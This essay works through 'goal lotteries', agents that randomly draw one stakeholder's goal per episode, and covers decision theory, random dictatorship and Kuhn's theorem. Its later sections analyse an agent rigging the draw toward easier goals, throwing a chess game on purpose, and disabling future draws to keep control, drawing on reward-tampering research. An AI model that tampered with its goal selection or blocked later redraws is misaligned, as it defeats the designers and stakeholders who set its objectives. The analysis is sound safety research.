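# Is an Agent That Chooses Its Goal by Lottery One Coherent Agent?

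## How an agent can draw its goal by lot

A goal lottery draws one goal at random, with fixed probabilities, and the agent pursues that goal for a whole run. The agent can be any system that acts, such as a robot or a program that schedules laboratory work. A designer might use a goal lottery when several people have a claim on the same system and their goals conflict. Each goal then has a chance of being drawn, and no run has to serve two goals at once.

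An agent built this way may be a single coherent agent, with one set of preferences behind everything it does, or it may be several agents that take turns at random. Decision theory, the study of what makes choices rational, usually takes its standard of coherence from expected utility theory.

### Policies, episodes and expected utility

A policy is a complete rule for acting: for every situation the agent can meet, it fixes an action, or the odds of each action. An episode is one complete run of the agent, from start to finish. A utility function attaches a number to each outcome an episode can have, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy can lead to several outcomes, so its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

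EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

A policy with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 3. An expected-utility agent makes choices that maximize the expected value of a single utility function.

The numbers can look arbitrary, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to ground them in preferences. Their theorem concerns gambles, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities (decision theorists usually call them lotteries). The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out the conditions, or axioms, that the agent's preferences have to meet. Four of them carry the theorem:

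- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

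With ≽ for "is at least as good as", the independence axiom reads:

L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N

for every gamble N and every probability p greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function exists whose expected value ranks gambles as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, much like a temperature scale. It is also only a description of the preferences. Nothing inside the agent has to correspond to it, so the test applies equally to a person and to a machine that stores no utilities at all.

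Independence is the most disputed of the four. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against it in 1953, and Stefánsson gives a version with small sums. Many people prefer £2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays £2,500 with 33 chances in 34 and otherwise nothing. But if they have only a 34% chance of getting whichever option they choose, and otherwise get nothing, many of the same people switch to the gamble. This switch violates independence, because each option in the second pair is the matching option in the first, mixed with £0 in the same proportion.

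Stefánsson also lists a fifth condition, the reduction of compound lotteries, which many presentations build into the definition of a gamble. It requires the agent to value two gambles equally if they give the same final outcomes the same probabilities, however many stages of chance each involves. This matters for a goal lottery because it adds a stage of chance before everything else the agent does.

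### One draw, one policy in control

Suppose that n stakeholders, meaning the people or groups whose goals are in the lottery, have utility functions u₁ to uₙ. The lottery then runs as follows:

1. For each stakeholder i, the designer finds the dictator policy πᵢ. This is the policy with the highest expected uᵢ, with no weight on anyone else's goal.
2. The designer fixes a probability λᵢ for each stakeholder. The probabilities add up to 1, and a fair draw makes them equal.
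3. At the start of the episode a random device picks one stakeholder, choosing i with probability λᵢ.
4. The policy πᵢ takes every action until the episode ends, and the other policies have no influence.

At no point does the procedure average the goals. An average appears only when someone works out what a stakeholder can expect before the draw. For stakeholder j the figure is

λ₁E[uⱼ | π₁] + λ₂E[uⱼ | π₂] + … + λₙE[uⱼ | πₙ]

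where E[uⱼ | πᵢ] is the expected value of j's utility when i's policy is in control. If no outcome scores below 0 for j, the total is at least λⱼ times what j would get from sole control.

Engineers already build systems with much of this structure in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines a mixture policy as a set of policies with a probability of selecting each. The policies in a mixture can pursue different objectives, a use that *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) traces to work from 2009. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposed learning a mixture that earns a high return while spreading the agent's visits over many goal states. A goal lottery is a mixture of dictator policies in which the agent draws one policy,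 once, at the start.

An older system, bootstrapped DQN, draws once per episode and sticks to the result. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) builds on DQN, a neural network that plays Atari video games by estimating the value of each available action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect to collect afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Bootstrapped DQN makes several such estimates, each on a separate branch of the network called a head; the Atari experiments used ten. At the start of each episode, the system picks one head at random, with equal probability, and follows the policy that is best by that head's estimates until the episode ends.

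The system draws a head at random in order to explore. The heads can give different value estimates for actions it has rarely tried, so following a random head sometimes leads it to try an untested plan. It keeps the same head for the whole episode, which gives it time to find out whether the plan works. Osband and colleagues tested how much this persistence matters on chains of states where reaching the best reward takes many consecutive steps in one direction. One variant drew a new head at every step. As the chains grew longer, only the version that kept one head for the whole episode continued to learn in reasonable time. On 49 Atari games, that version reached human-level scores about 30% faster than ordinary DQN on average, though its peak scores were roughly the same.

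All ten heads estimate the same reward, the game's score, but they favor different strategies for increasing it. Bootstrapped DQN is therefore structured like a goal lottery but has no conflict between goals.

### Ana, Ben and the two slots

For example, a scientific instrument has two time slots, and Ana and Ben each have a project that needs both, so only one can be finished. A finished project is worth 1 to its owner and 0 to the other person, and an unfinished project is worth nothing to anyone. Ana's dictator policy books both slots for Ana, and Ben's books both for Ben. A fair draw chooses which policy the agent follows, each with probability 1/2.

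| Arrangement | Utility to Ana | Utility to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gets both slots | 1 | 0 |
| Ben gets both slots | 0 | 1 |
| One slot each | 0 | 0 |
| Fair draw (expected utility before the draw) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Sharing is the worst arrangement in the table, even though it looks like the natural compromise. Tossing a fresh coin for each slot would be better but still wasteful, because the two slots would go to different people half the time and each project would have only a 1/4 chance of completion. As with the chain of states, the payoff depends on finishing one plan.

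The two 1s in the table reflect an assumption that finishing matters equally to Ana and Ben. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves each person's zero point and unit open, so it gives no way to compare Ana's utilities with Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two people who rank the same three holidays identically, although one finds the best of them a dream come true and the other finds it only the least bad of three poor options.

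Judged ex ante, meaning before the draw and by the chances it gives, a fair draw treats Ana and Ben equally, with an expected utility of 1/2 each. Judged ex post, meaning after the draw and by its result, it leaves one of them with everything and the other with nothing. Economists also apply these terms to efficiency. In *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022) call a lottery ex post efficient if no result it might produce could be changed to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Ex ante efficiency is stricter because it also requires that no other lottery would improve someone's chances without worsening anyone else's.

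In one of their cases, five people each approve of some of four outcomes. All four outcomes pass the ex post test. Yet a coin toss between two of them gives one person no chance of an outcome she approves of, while a toss between the other two gives her a chance of 1/2 without changing anyone else's chances. The fair draw between Ana and Ben passes both tests because the instrument can complete at most one project, and under the draw it always completes one.

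All of this assumes that people report their goals truthfully. Voting theorists call this kind of draw a random dictatorship. The classic treatment, Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), describes a scheme, already discussed in earlier papers, that puts every ballot in a hat, draws one and adopts its first choice. A voter can never gain by naming a false favourite, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the result.

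Gibbard listed the hat among his "unattractive examples", but his theorem was bad news for anyone hoping to find something better. Suppose voters rank at least three alternatives without ties, and the scheme gives nobody a reason to misreport their ranking and never picks an alternative that everyone ranks below the same other alternative. Then the scheme has to be a lottery among dictators, by a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein.

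Such a lottery can miss a good compromise. If Ana and Ben could each have used one slot to finish a smaller project worth 0.6 to its owner, both would have preferred splitting the slots to a draw worth 0.5, but the draw would never have produced that split. In the example the split is worthless, so this objection does not apply.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply random dictatorship to AI models whose decisions affect many people. The designer fixes the weights λᵢ in advance, draws one participant and deploys the model that suits that participant best. In their setting, as long as reports cannot change the weights, participants never do worse in expectation by reporting honestly than by misreporting, even if they don't know the weights. They regard keeping a separate model for each person and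 picking one at random as the naive implementation, and show that a single model with randomized answers can match its expected results, exactly or as closely as one likes.

### Three questions about coherence

Asking whether the system that books the instrument is coherent can mean three things, and the answers need not agree.

Once the draw has settled on a goal, the system behaves as a coherent expected-utility agent for the rest of the episode. If the draw falls on Ana, for example, a single policy takes control, and by construction it maximizes the expected value of Ana's utility function. In practice, a learned policy, such as a head of bootstrapped DQN, is based on estimates and may fall short of the best policy for its goal.

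Is the whole system, including the draw, coherent? Over a hundred episodes under identical conditions, an observer would see the instrument go to Ana about fifty times and to Ben about fifty times. Neither Ana's utility function nor Ben's fits that record, because maximizing either one would have given that person both slots every time. Some other single utility function might still fit.

Is it coherent to prefer the lottery to each of its possible results? Here the preferences belong to whoever chose to install the draw. A laboratory director might think that tossing a coin is better than simply giving Ana the slots, and also better than simply giving them to Ben. Let U be the director's own utility function. If the director values the draw only by who ends up with the instrument, its expected utility is

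½U(Ana gets both slots) + ½U(Ben gets both slots)

and the average of two numbers cannot be higher than both of them. By that calculation the director's preference is incoherent. Many people nevertheless find it perfectly sensible, and the economist Peter Diamond built an objection to the independence axiom on a preference of just this kind: the toss gives Ana and Ben a fair chance each, and a direct award does not.

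## When one utility function can explain the lottery

The instrument goes to Ana in about half of all episodes and to Ben in the rest. If a single utility function explains this, it must differ from both Ana's and Ben's. A lottery over policies is optimal for a utility function U only if every policy it might draw is optimal for U. In the example, U would therefore have to value giving both slots to Ana exactly as much as giving both to Ben.

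### Why the lottery can tie but never win

Call the lottery L, and let it draw policy πᵢ with probability λᵢ. Whatever happens in an episode happens under one of the policies, so the probability of an outcome under L is the average of its probabilities under the separate policies, weighted by the λᵢ. Expected utility weights outcomes by those probabilities, so it averages in the same way:

EU(L) = λ₁EU(π₁) + λ₂EU(π₂) + … + λₙEU(πₙ)

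Mathematically, expected utility is linear in the mixing probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017) use the same equation in *Servant of Many Masters* for an agent that serves several people, picks a policy at random at the start and follows it from then on.

Now let M be the highest expected utility that any available policy can reach. Subtracting both sides of the equation from M gives

M − EU(L) = λ₁(M − EU(π₁)) + λ₂(M − EU(π₂)) + … + λₙ(M − EU(πₙ))

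No term on the right can be negative, because no policy scores above M. The left side is therefore zero only if every policy with a positive chance of selection scores exactly M. Conversely, if they all score M, so does the lottery. Since L can never score more than M, no utility function of this kind ranks the lottery strictly above the best policy in it.

The same equation gives the size of the loss. Under Ana's utility function, her policy scores 1 and Ben's scores 0, so a fair draw scores 1/2 less than the best policy. A draw that gave Ben a one in a hundred chance would score only 0.01 less, but it would still be suboptimal.

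*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) makes the usual point that, because expected utility is linear in probabilities, an expected-utility maximizer always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. In *Why Be Random?* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Icard extends this point to any convex way of scoring options, meaning one on which a mixture never scores more than the average of its parts. Randomizing cannot be strictly better on any such score, so a strict preference for the draw, like the laboratory director's, requires a score that is not convex.

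The proof assumes that a policy leads to the same outcomes whether a coin selects it or someone installs it directly. Icard states a similar assumption explicitly and notes that it fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your strategy before moving. It could also fail in the laboratory. If Ben would sabotage the instrument after a direct award to Ana but would accept losing a toss, then Ana's policy does better when it wins the toss than when the director chooses it. The toss is then valuable because it changes Ben's behaviour, and ordinary expected utility can account for that.

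Icard also shows that access to a random device can help an agent with limited memory. This doesn't justify the goal lottery, in which the agent draws once and keeps the result. The agent could have followed any of the policies it might draw without drawing, and at least one of them does as well as the lottery.

### A joint project worth 0.4 or 0.6

Suppose that Ana and Ben could also spend both slots on a joint project, worth the same amount w to each of them. An obvious candidate for U is a weighted sum of their utilities:

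U = αu(Ana) + (1 − α)u(Ben)

where α, the weight on Ana, lies between 0 and 1. Giving Ana both slots scores α, giving Ben both slots scores 1 − α, and the joint project scores w whatever the weights are. Both dictator policies can be optimal only if α equals 1 − α, which means equal weights, and only if w is no more than 1/2.

| Weight on Ana | Ana gets both slots | Ben gets both slots | Joint project worth 0.4 | Joint project worth 0.6 |
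|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the joint project is worth 0.4 to each, a utility function with equal weights can explain the lottery. Both dictator policies score 0.5 and the joint project scores 0.4, so each dictator policy is optimal, and so is a fair draw between them.

If the joint project is worth 0.6 to each of them, no weights make the lottery optimal. Ana's policy is best when α is above 0.6, and Ben's is best when α is below 0.4. In between, the joint project beats both. Both Ana and Ben would also prefer the joint project to the lottery.

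The missing weights and the better alternative imply each other. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal (ex ante efficient) policy maximizes some weighted sum of the people's utilities, with no weight below zero. Conversely, if a policy maximizes a sum with positive weights, no alternative can be better for everyone, because that alternative would have a higher sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* uses the same reasoning to show that nothing Pareto-dominates a mixture of policies that are all optimal for the same weights.

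Critch and Russell give an example with the same structure as the 0.6 case. Two people share a cake, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Giving one person the whole cake maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities only if that person's weight is above 2/3. For any weights between 1/3 and 2/3, splitting the cake is best. A coin toss for the whole cake is worth only 15 to each person, so it is never optimal.

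A utility function that is not a weighted sum can still fit the lottery when the joint project is worth 0.6. Let U be the larger of the two people's utilities. Each dictator policy then scores 1, the joint project scores 0.6, and the fair draw is optimal. A director might have such preferences, perhaps because she cares only about one outstanding result, not who gets it. But she would then prefer an arrangement that both Ana and Ben would reject in advance.

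Even where equal weights fit, they don't explain the odds of the draw. A lottery that gave Ana a 90% chance would be just as optimal, and so would always choosing Ana. An observer who knew only U could predict that one person would get both slots, but could not predict an even split over a hundred episodes.

The tie also depends on the exact chances of success. Without the joint project, if Ana's project succeeds with probability 0.9 when she has both slots, and Ben's with probability 0.6 when he has both, equal weights favour Ana. To restore the tie, the weight on Ana has to fall to 0.4, so that both policies score 0.36. If the chances change from one episode to the next, no fixed weights can keep the tie in every episode.

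Varying chances can make the lottery wasteful as well. Suppose that in half of all episodes Ana has a 0.9 chance and Ben a 0.6 chance, and in the other half the numbers are reversed. Under a fair draw, each has an average chance of 0.375 per episode. A policy that always served whoever had the better chance would raise that to 0.45. A lottery between two fixed goals can't match this, because an agent that has drawn Ana serves her even when Ben has the better chance.

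### Three ways to force a fit

If any function counts as a utility function, some utility function will always fit the agent's behavior. The simplest is a constant function. If every outcome scores 7, every policy is optimal, including the goal lottery and a policy that leaves the instrument switched off.

Another way is to reward the system for doing whatever it does. Let U be 1 if the system makes the bookings it was going to make anyway, and 0 otherwise. Ortega and colleagues observe that one can construct such an objective for any policy, so calling a policy optimal is meaningful only relative to an objective. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat this as a problem that every measure of goal pursuit has to solve. They solve it by defining utility over things other than the system's own actions, such as the states of the world those actions bring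 about, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative.

The most interesting forced fit uses the draw itself. A draw-dependent utility function scores each result by the goal that the lottery drew:

U*(i, result) = uᵢ(result)

If the draw selects Ana, U* assigns 1 to her finished project and 0 to Ben's. If it selects Ben, the values are swapped. As long as the agent can't control the draw, the goal lottery maximizes the expected value of U*, because πᵢ is by definition the best policy for uᵢ and the agent follows it exactly when the draw selects i. In the original example, the lottery's expected value is 1, the highest possible, while always serving Ana would give 1/2.

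This does not contradict the linearity result, which compared policies by a utility function that ignores the draw, because U* takes the draw into account. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a consequentialist reward as one that depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. If an outcome is just a list of finished projects, U* does not meet this definition, since the same finished project scores 1 after one draw and 0 after another. U* does meet it if the description of the outcome includes the draw, but then "Ana's project finished after a draw for Ana" and "Ana's project finished after a draw for Ben" count as different outcomes.

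U* is closely related to the weighted sum. Critch and Russell describe an imaginary decision problem in which a weighted coin flip decides whose utility function counts, but the agent never sees the result. The agent's expected utility is then the sum of the two people's expected utilities, weighted by the coin's probabilities. So a goal lottery and a weighted-sum maximizer can share the utility function U* and differ only in whether the agent sees the result.

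That difference matters when the joint project is worth 0.6. An agent that cannot see the coin does best by choosing the joint project, which scores 0.6 on U* however the coin landed. An agent that can see the coin serves the winner and scores 1. But Ana and Ben each expect only 0.5 from the agent that can see the coin, compared with 0.6 from the one that cannot. A high score on U* is therefore no evidence that the agent serves the people in the lottery well.

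### Rigging the draw

So far the agent has had no control over the draw. Suppose now that an agent maximizes the expected value of U* from before the draw and has some way to fix the result. Ana's project again succeeds with probability 0.9 and Ben's with probability 0.6. Leaving the draw alone gives

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75

and fixing it in Ana's favour gives 0.9. The agent gains 0.15 by rigging the draw, even though it has no attachment to Ana. Her goal is simply easier to achieve. It would still gain if the tampering lowered either project's chance of success by 0.1, since 0.8 is more than 0.75.

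If vᵢ is the best expected score the agent can achieve on goal i, the value of the draw is λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ, which is again linear in the probabilities. An agent that can choose the probabilities will therefore give probability 1 to the goal with the highest vᵢ. It has nothing to gain from changing them only when all the vᵢ are equal, as in the original example, and that equality depends on the units of each utility function. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten would leave her preferences unchanged but give the agent a strong reason to rig the draw in her favor. A designer could rescale each utility function so that every vᵢ equals 1, but would have to do it again whenever the chances of success changed.

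Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed a formal account of this problem. They study agents that find out what to pursue while they are already acting. A history h is everything the agent does and observes in an episode, and a learning process assigns a probability to each possible reward function R, given the history. The agent tries to maximize

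V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

which scores each history by whatever reward function the process settles on. If the history includes the draw, and the draw settles the reward function, this is the expected value of U*.

A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over histories, and *unriggable* otherwise. It is *uninfluenceable*, a stricter condition than unriggable, if the environment alone determines the reward function and the agent only discovers what it is.

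Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. One candidate reward function gives 10 for becoming a banker, and the other gives 1 for becoming a doctor. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 minus the penalty is 9, which is more than 1, although asking the father would have been better by either reward function taken alone. They prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to accept a sure loss on every candidate reward function, but that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces this behaviour.

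The paper also tests small simulated agents that learn by trial and reward in a grid of twelve squares. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask either of them. Until it asked, each reward function counted for half of its score. Going straight for the banker's money therefore scored 4.9 under this process, but −0.1 by the correct reward function. A U* maximizer might avoid a draw for a similar reason if the rules gave it credit for easy goals until the draw happened.

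An agent can manipulate the draw without changing the odds, and an auditor who counted only how often each reward function came up would miss this. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays white in a chess game if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and is rewarded for winning either way. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent prefers to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

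A draw the agent cannot influence avoids both problems. In the paper's illustration, an agent told to maximize the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago can learn what the function is but not change it, while an agent told to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. For Ana and Ben, the director could toss the coin and record the result before switching the agent on, and tie the goal to the toss itself so that altering the record would not change the goal.

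In the goal lottery as the designer built it, no policy can tamper with the draw, because none is in control before it happens. A goal lottery and a U* maximizer therefore behave identically when the draw can't be influenced, but can behave differently when it can. Which of the two the designer ends up with may depend on how the system is trained. Training each dictator policy separately, on episodes that begin after the draw, gives no reward for tampering. Training one policy on U* from before the draw would reward tampering whenever the policy found a way to do it.

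### Disabling the next draw

A dictator policy can also have a different incentive, one that does not come from U*. Suppose the system will run for two episodes, with a fair draw before each, and a project finished in either episode is worth 1 to its owner. The first draw selects Ana. If her utility function counts both episodes, her policy's expected utility is 1 from the present episode plus 1/2 from the next, or 1.5. Disabling the second draw and keeping control would raise it to 2.

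The gain grows with the number of episodes. Over ten episodes, keeping control is worth 10 to Ana, and allowing fresh draws is worth 5.5. Unlike rigging, the gain doesn't depend on one project being easier than the other. An agent that maximized U* afresh in each episode would score 2 over the two episodes with or without the second draw, because it would get full credit for serving whoever won.

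The remedy is to limit which outcomes count toward each drawn goal. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents to optimize one step at a time, uses a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Under this criterion, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path in a causal diagram runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its utility. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has such paths to all its later states and rewards, while the agent that *MONA* proposes has them only to the present step.

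In the two-episode example, the path runs from an action in the first episode, through the second draw, to Ana's utility in the second episode. If the designer lets u(Ana) count only results from the current episode, the path ends before it reaches her utility, and the incentive to interfere with the draw disappears. Her policy keeps its incentives within the episode, so it can still plan across both slots. The incentive to interfere returns if her utility counts results from later episodes. For example, if Ana's project takes three episodes to finish, a utility function that counts the finished project gives her policy a reason to interfere with the draws in between.

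### Which fits carry information

A utility function that fits a system's behavior is informative if it rules out things the system could have done. MacDermott and colleagues quantify this by comparing how well someone could predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, perhaps imperfectly, with how well they could do by guessing at random. A score of zero means that the utility function predicts no better than random guessing.

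The original instrument, with no joint project, allows four bookings: both slots for Ana, both for Ben, or one each in either order. Perfect prediction scores the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. For the goal lottery, the measure gives these results:

| Utility function | Score | What an observer could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | Nothing |
| Equal weights on Ana and Ben | 0.69 | One person gets both slots |
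| U*, with the draw known | 1.39 | The winner of the draw gets both slots |
| Reward for making its usual bookings, with the draw known | 1.39 | The winner of the draw gets both slots |

Equal weights rule out the split bookings but leave a tie between Ana and Ben. U* breaks the tie by using the draw. MacDermott and colleagues similarly argue that an observer can fully see what an agent that takes instructions is aiming at only if the utility function can refer to the instruction.

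The last row has the same score as U*, but it is empty because it can be written only once the bookings are known, and it doesn't predict what the system will do if the situation changes. Suppose the instrument breaks down while a second one stands idle. U* implies that the system will move the winner's project to the working instrument, while a reward for the usual bookings implies that it will keep booking the broken one.

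U* is therefore a substantive description of the system, but it is accurate only after the draw. If it also held before the draw, the system would give something up to rig the toss whenever one project was more likely to succeed, and a goal lottery has no policy before the draw that could do this. Ordinary episodes cannot show which kind of system the director has, because both kinds produce the same bookings. To find out, the director would have to give the system a chance to interfere with the draw, in a setting where interference did no harm, and see whether it took that chance.

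## Replacing the lottery with one randomizing policy

A goal lottery randomly picks one of several policies to control the system. Sometimes a single policy that randomizes as it acts can produce the same bookings with the same probabilities. In that case, nobody could tell from a record of the system's behavior whether it has one policy or several, and the number of policies is only a fact about how the designer built it.

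### Moving the draw into the first booking

Game theorists distinguish two ways to randomize. In a mixed strategy, a player picks a complete plan at random before the game and then carries it out. In a behavior strategy, she randomizes separately at each decision. A goal lottery is a mixed strategy over the dictator policies.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behavior strategy, which randomizes separately at each move, and still reach each point in the game with the same probability. Perfect recall means that the player never forgets what she knew and chose at earlier moves.

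For Ana and Ben, the equivalent policy books the first slot for Ana or Ben with probability 1/2 each, then books the second slot for the same person. Ana gets both slots half the time and Ben gets both the other half, as under the lottery.

In general, the odds at each step come from Bayes' rule. After a history h, the policy takes action a with probability

b(a | h) = Σᵢ λᵢ P(h | πᵢ) πᵢ(a | h) / Σᵢ λᵢ P(h | πᵢ)

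where P(h | πᵢ) is the probability that h would have happened under πᵢ. Policies that rarely lead to h therefore have little influence after it.

The open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which a player chooses between a and b, and may later choose between e and f, but only if she chose b. Her mixed strategy gives the plans (a, e), (a, f), (b, e) and (b, f) probabilities of 1/12, 4/12, 2/12 and 5/12. The equivalent behavior strategy chooses b with probability 7/12. It then chooses e with probability 2/7, because the plan (b, e) has 2/7 of the total probability of the plans that start with b. Multiplying 7/12 by 2/7 gives 2/12, the probability of (b, e) under the mixed strategy.

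The single policy can wait to randomize until the two dictator policies diverge. If both began by calibrating the instrument, it would calibrate too. If the dictator policies themselves involve chance, the single policy can randomize over several steps. Suppose Ana's policy calibrates with probability 0.9 and Ben's with probability 0.3. Under a fair draw, the single policy calibrates with probability 0.6. If it calibrates, it continues as Ana's policy with probability 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. If it doesn't, it continues as Ana's policy with probability 0.05/0.4, or 0.125.

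The single policy produces the same runs as the lottery with the same probabilities, so the two have the same expected value under every utility function defined on runs. Using Kuhn's theorem to replace the lottery therefore doesn't avoid the linearity of expected utility.

The replacement changes what a draw-dependent utility function can refer to. The toss is now part of the agent's first choice, so the director can no longer record it before switching the agent on, and the booking may be the only record.

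### An agent that forgets the first slot

Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. *Game Theory* proves this with an example that has the same structure as the two slots. A player makes two choices and no longer knows the first when she makes the second.

Suppose the agent books the first slot for Ana with probability p and, having forgotten the result, books the second for her with probability q. Ana gets both slots with probability pq, and Ben gets both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The slots go to different people with probability

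p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This is zero only if p and q are both 1 or both 0, so the agent can avoid wasting the slots only by always serving the same person. No choice of p and q gives both people more than a 1/4 chance of finishing.

The goal lottery still works for this forgetful agent, since Ana's policy books every slot for Ana and doesn't need to know what was booked earlier. The information missing from the agent's memory is stored in which policy is in control.

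Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out. If every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy, the player must have perfect recall. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is also necessary in a wider class of games, where players may have infinitely many actions to choose from. An agent without perfect recall may still be able to match many lotteries, but not all of them.

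Foo and Schipper study players who don't know all their options at the start. Such a player can only draw among partial plans, because some of the actions in the complete plans have not occurred to her. They prove that perfect recall still guarantees an equivalent behavior strategy, as long as the player never invents a false past to explain how she arrived where she is. The converse no longer holds in general.

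### Matching the averages without memory

Much of reinforcement learning uses policies with no memory. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken. A Markovian policy picks an action, or sets the probability of each action, based only on the current state.

If its dictator policies involve no chance, the goal lottery is what *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls a finite mixture of deterministic policies.

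A Markovian policy may be unable to reproduce the lottery's runs, but it can reproduce a kind of average over them. The occupancy measure of a policy, μ(s, a), is the expected number of times in an episode that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later visits counting for less if the model discounts the future. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that under mild conditions some Markovian policy has the same occupancy measure as any given policy. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the formula is

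π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s)

where μ(s) is the expected number of visits to s. The memoryless policy takes each action as often in a state as the original policy does on average. Laroche and colleagues apply the result to a policy that picks one of N policies uniformly at the start of each episode, which is the form of a fair goal lottery.

They believed that nobody had formally proved even the simplest version of the theorem, but *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) had already credited a version of it to Feinberg and Rothblum.

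Laroche and colleagues also give a small example of what the match leaves out. An agent has one state and two actions, one that repeats the state and one that ends the episode. The original policy repeats the state exactly n times and then stops. If n is 3 and there is no discounting, the memoryless policy repeats with probability 3/4 at every step and otherwise stops. It also repeats three times on average, but it repeats exactly three times in only about 11% of episodes. Sometimes it stops at once or continues for much longer.

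Laroche and colleagues prove that any run with a positive probability under the original policy also has a positive probability under the memoryless policy that replaces it. The replacement can also add runs, and in the laboratory the added runs are the ones in which nobody finishes.

### A fresh coin for each slot

Suppose the state includes only which slot the agent is filling. Under the lottery, each slot goes to Ana half the time, so the formula gives a policy that tosses a fresh coin for each slot. The table compares this policy with the lottery and with Kuhn's replacement. In the last column, each slot is useful by itself and adds 1/2 to its owner's utility.

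| Arrangement | Both slots for Ana | Both slots for Ben | One slot each | Ana's expected utility if her project needs both slots | Ana's expected utility if each slot is worth 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal lottery | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin for the first slot, same person for the second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fresh coin for each slot | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Ben's figures are the same as Ana's. In every row each expects one slot, and the occupancy measure records only that expectation. The loss from fresh coins grows with the length of the project. A project that needs ten slots would finish with probability 1/1,024 under fresh coins but 1/2 under the lottery.

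This may seem to contradict another result in the same paper, that a policy's expected return depends only on its occupancy measure. That result covers returns that add up rewards for single states and actions:

expected return = Σ r(s, a) μ(s, a)

Ana's utility has this form when each slot has its own value. But if her project needs both slots, the value of the second booking depends on the first, and a state that includes only the slot number can't represent that dependence.

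Including the calendar in the state solves the problem. If the agent can see who has the first slot, "second slot to Ana when Ana already has the first" becomes an action in a state and can carry a reward of 1. Under the formula, the agent then gives the second slot to whoever has the first. The memoryless policy produces the same runs as the lottery because the agent can read the calendar instead of remembering who got the first slot.

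Fresh coins can even be better than the lottery. Let one slot alone be worth s to its owner, and both together 1. The lottery gives each person 1/2, while fresh coins give

¼ × 1 + ½ × s

which is larger whenever s is more than 1/2. If Ana and Ben could each get 0.8 from a single slot, fresh coins would be worth 0.65 to each of them. Staying with one person for the whole episode helps only when the second slot adds more than the first.

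### One model in place of many

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a single model to match the expected results of a random dictatorship in a case where the choices do have separate values. The model receives a stream of queries, each with two possible answers.

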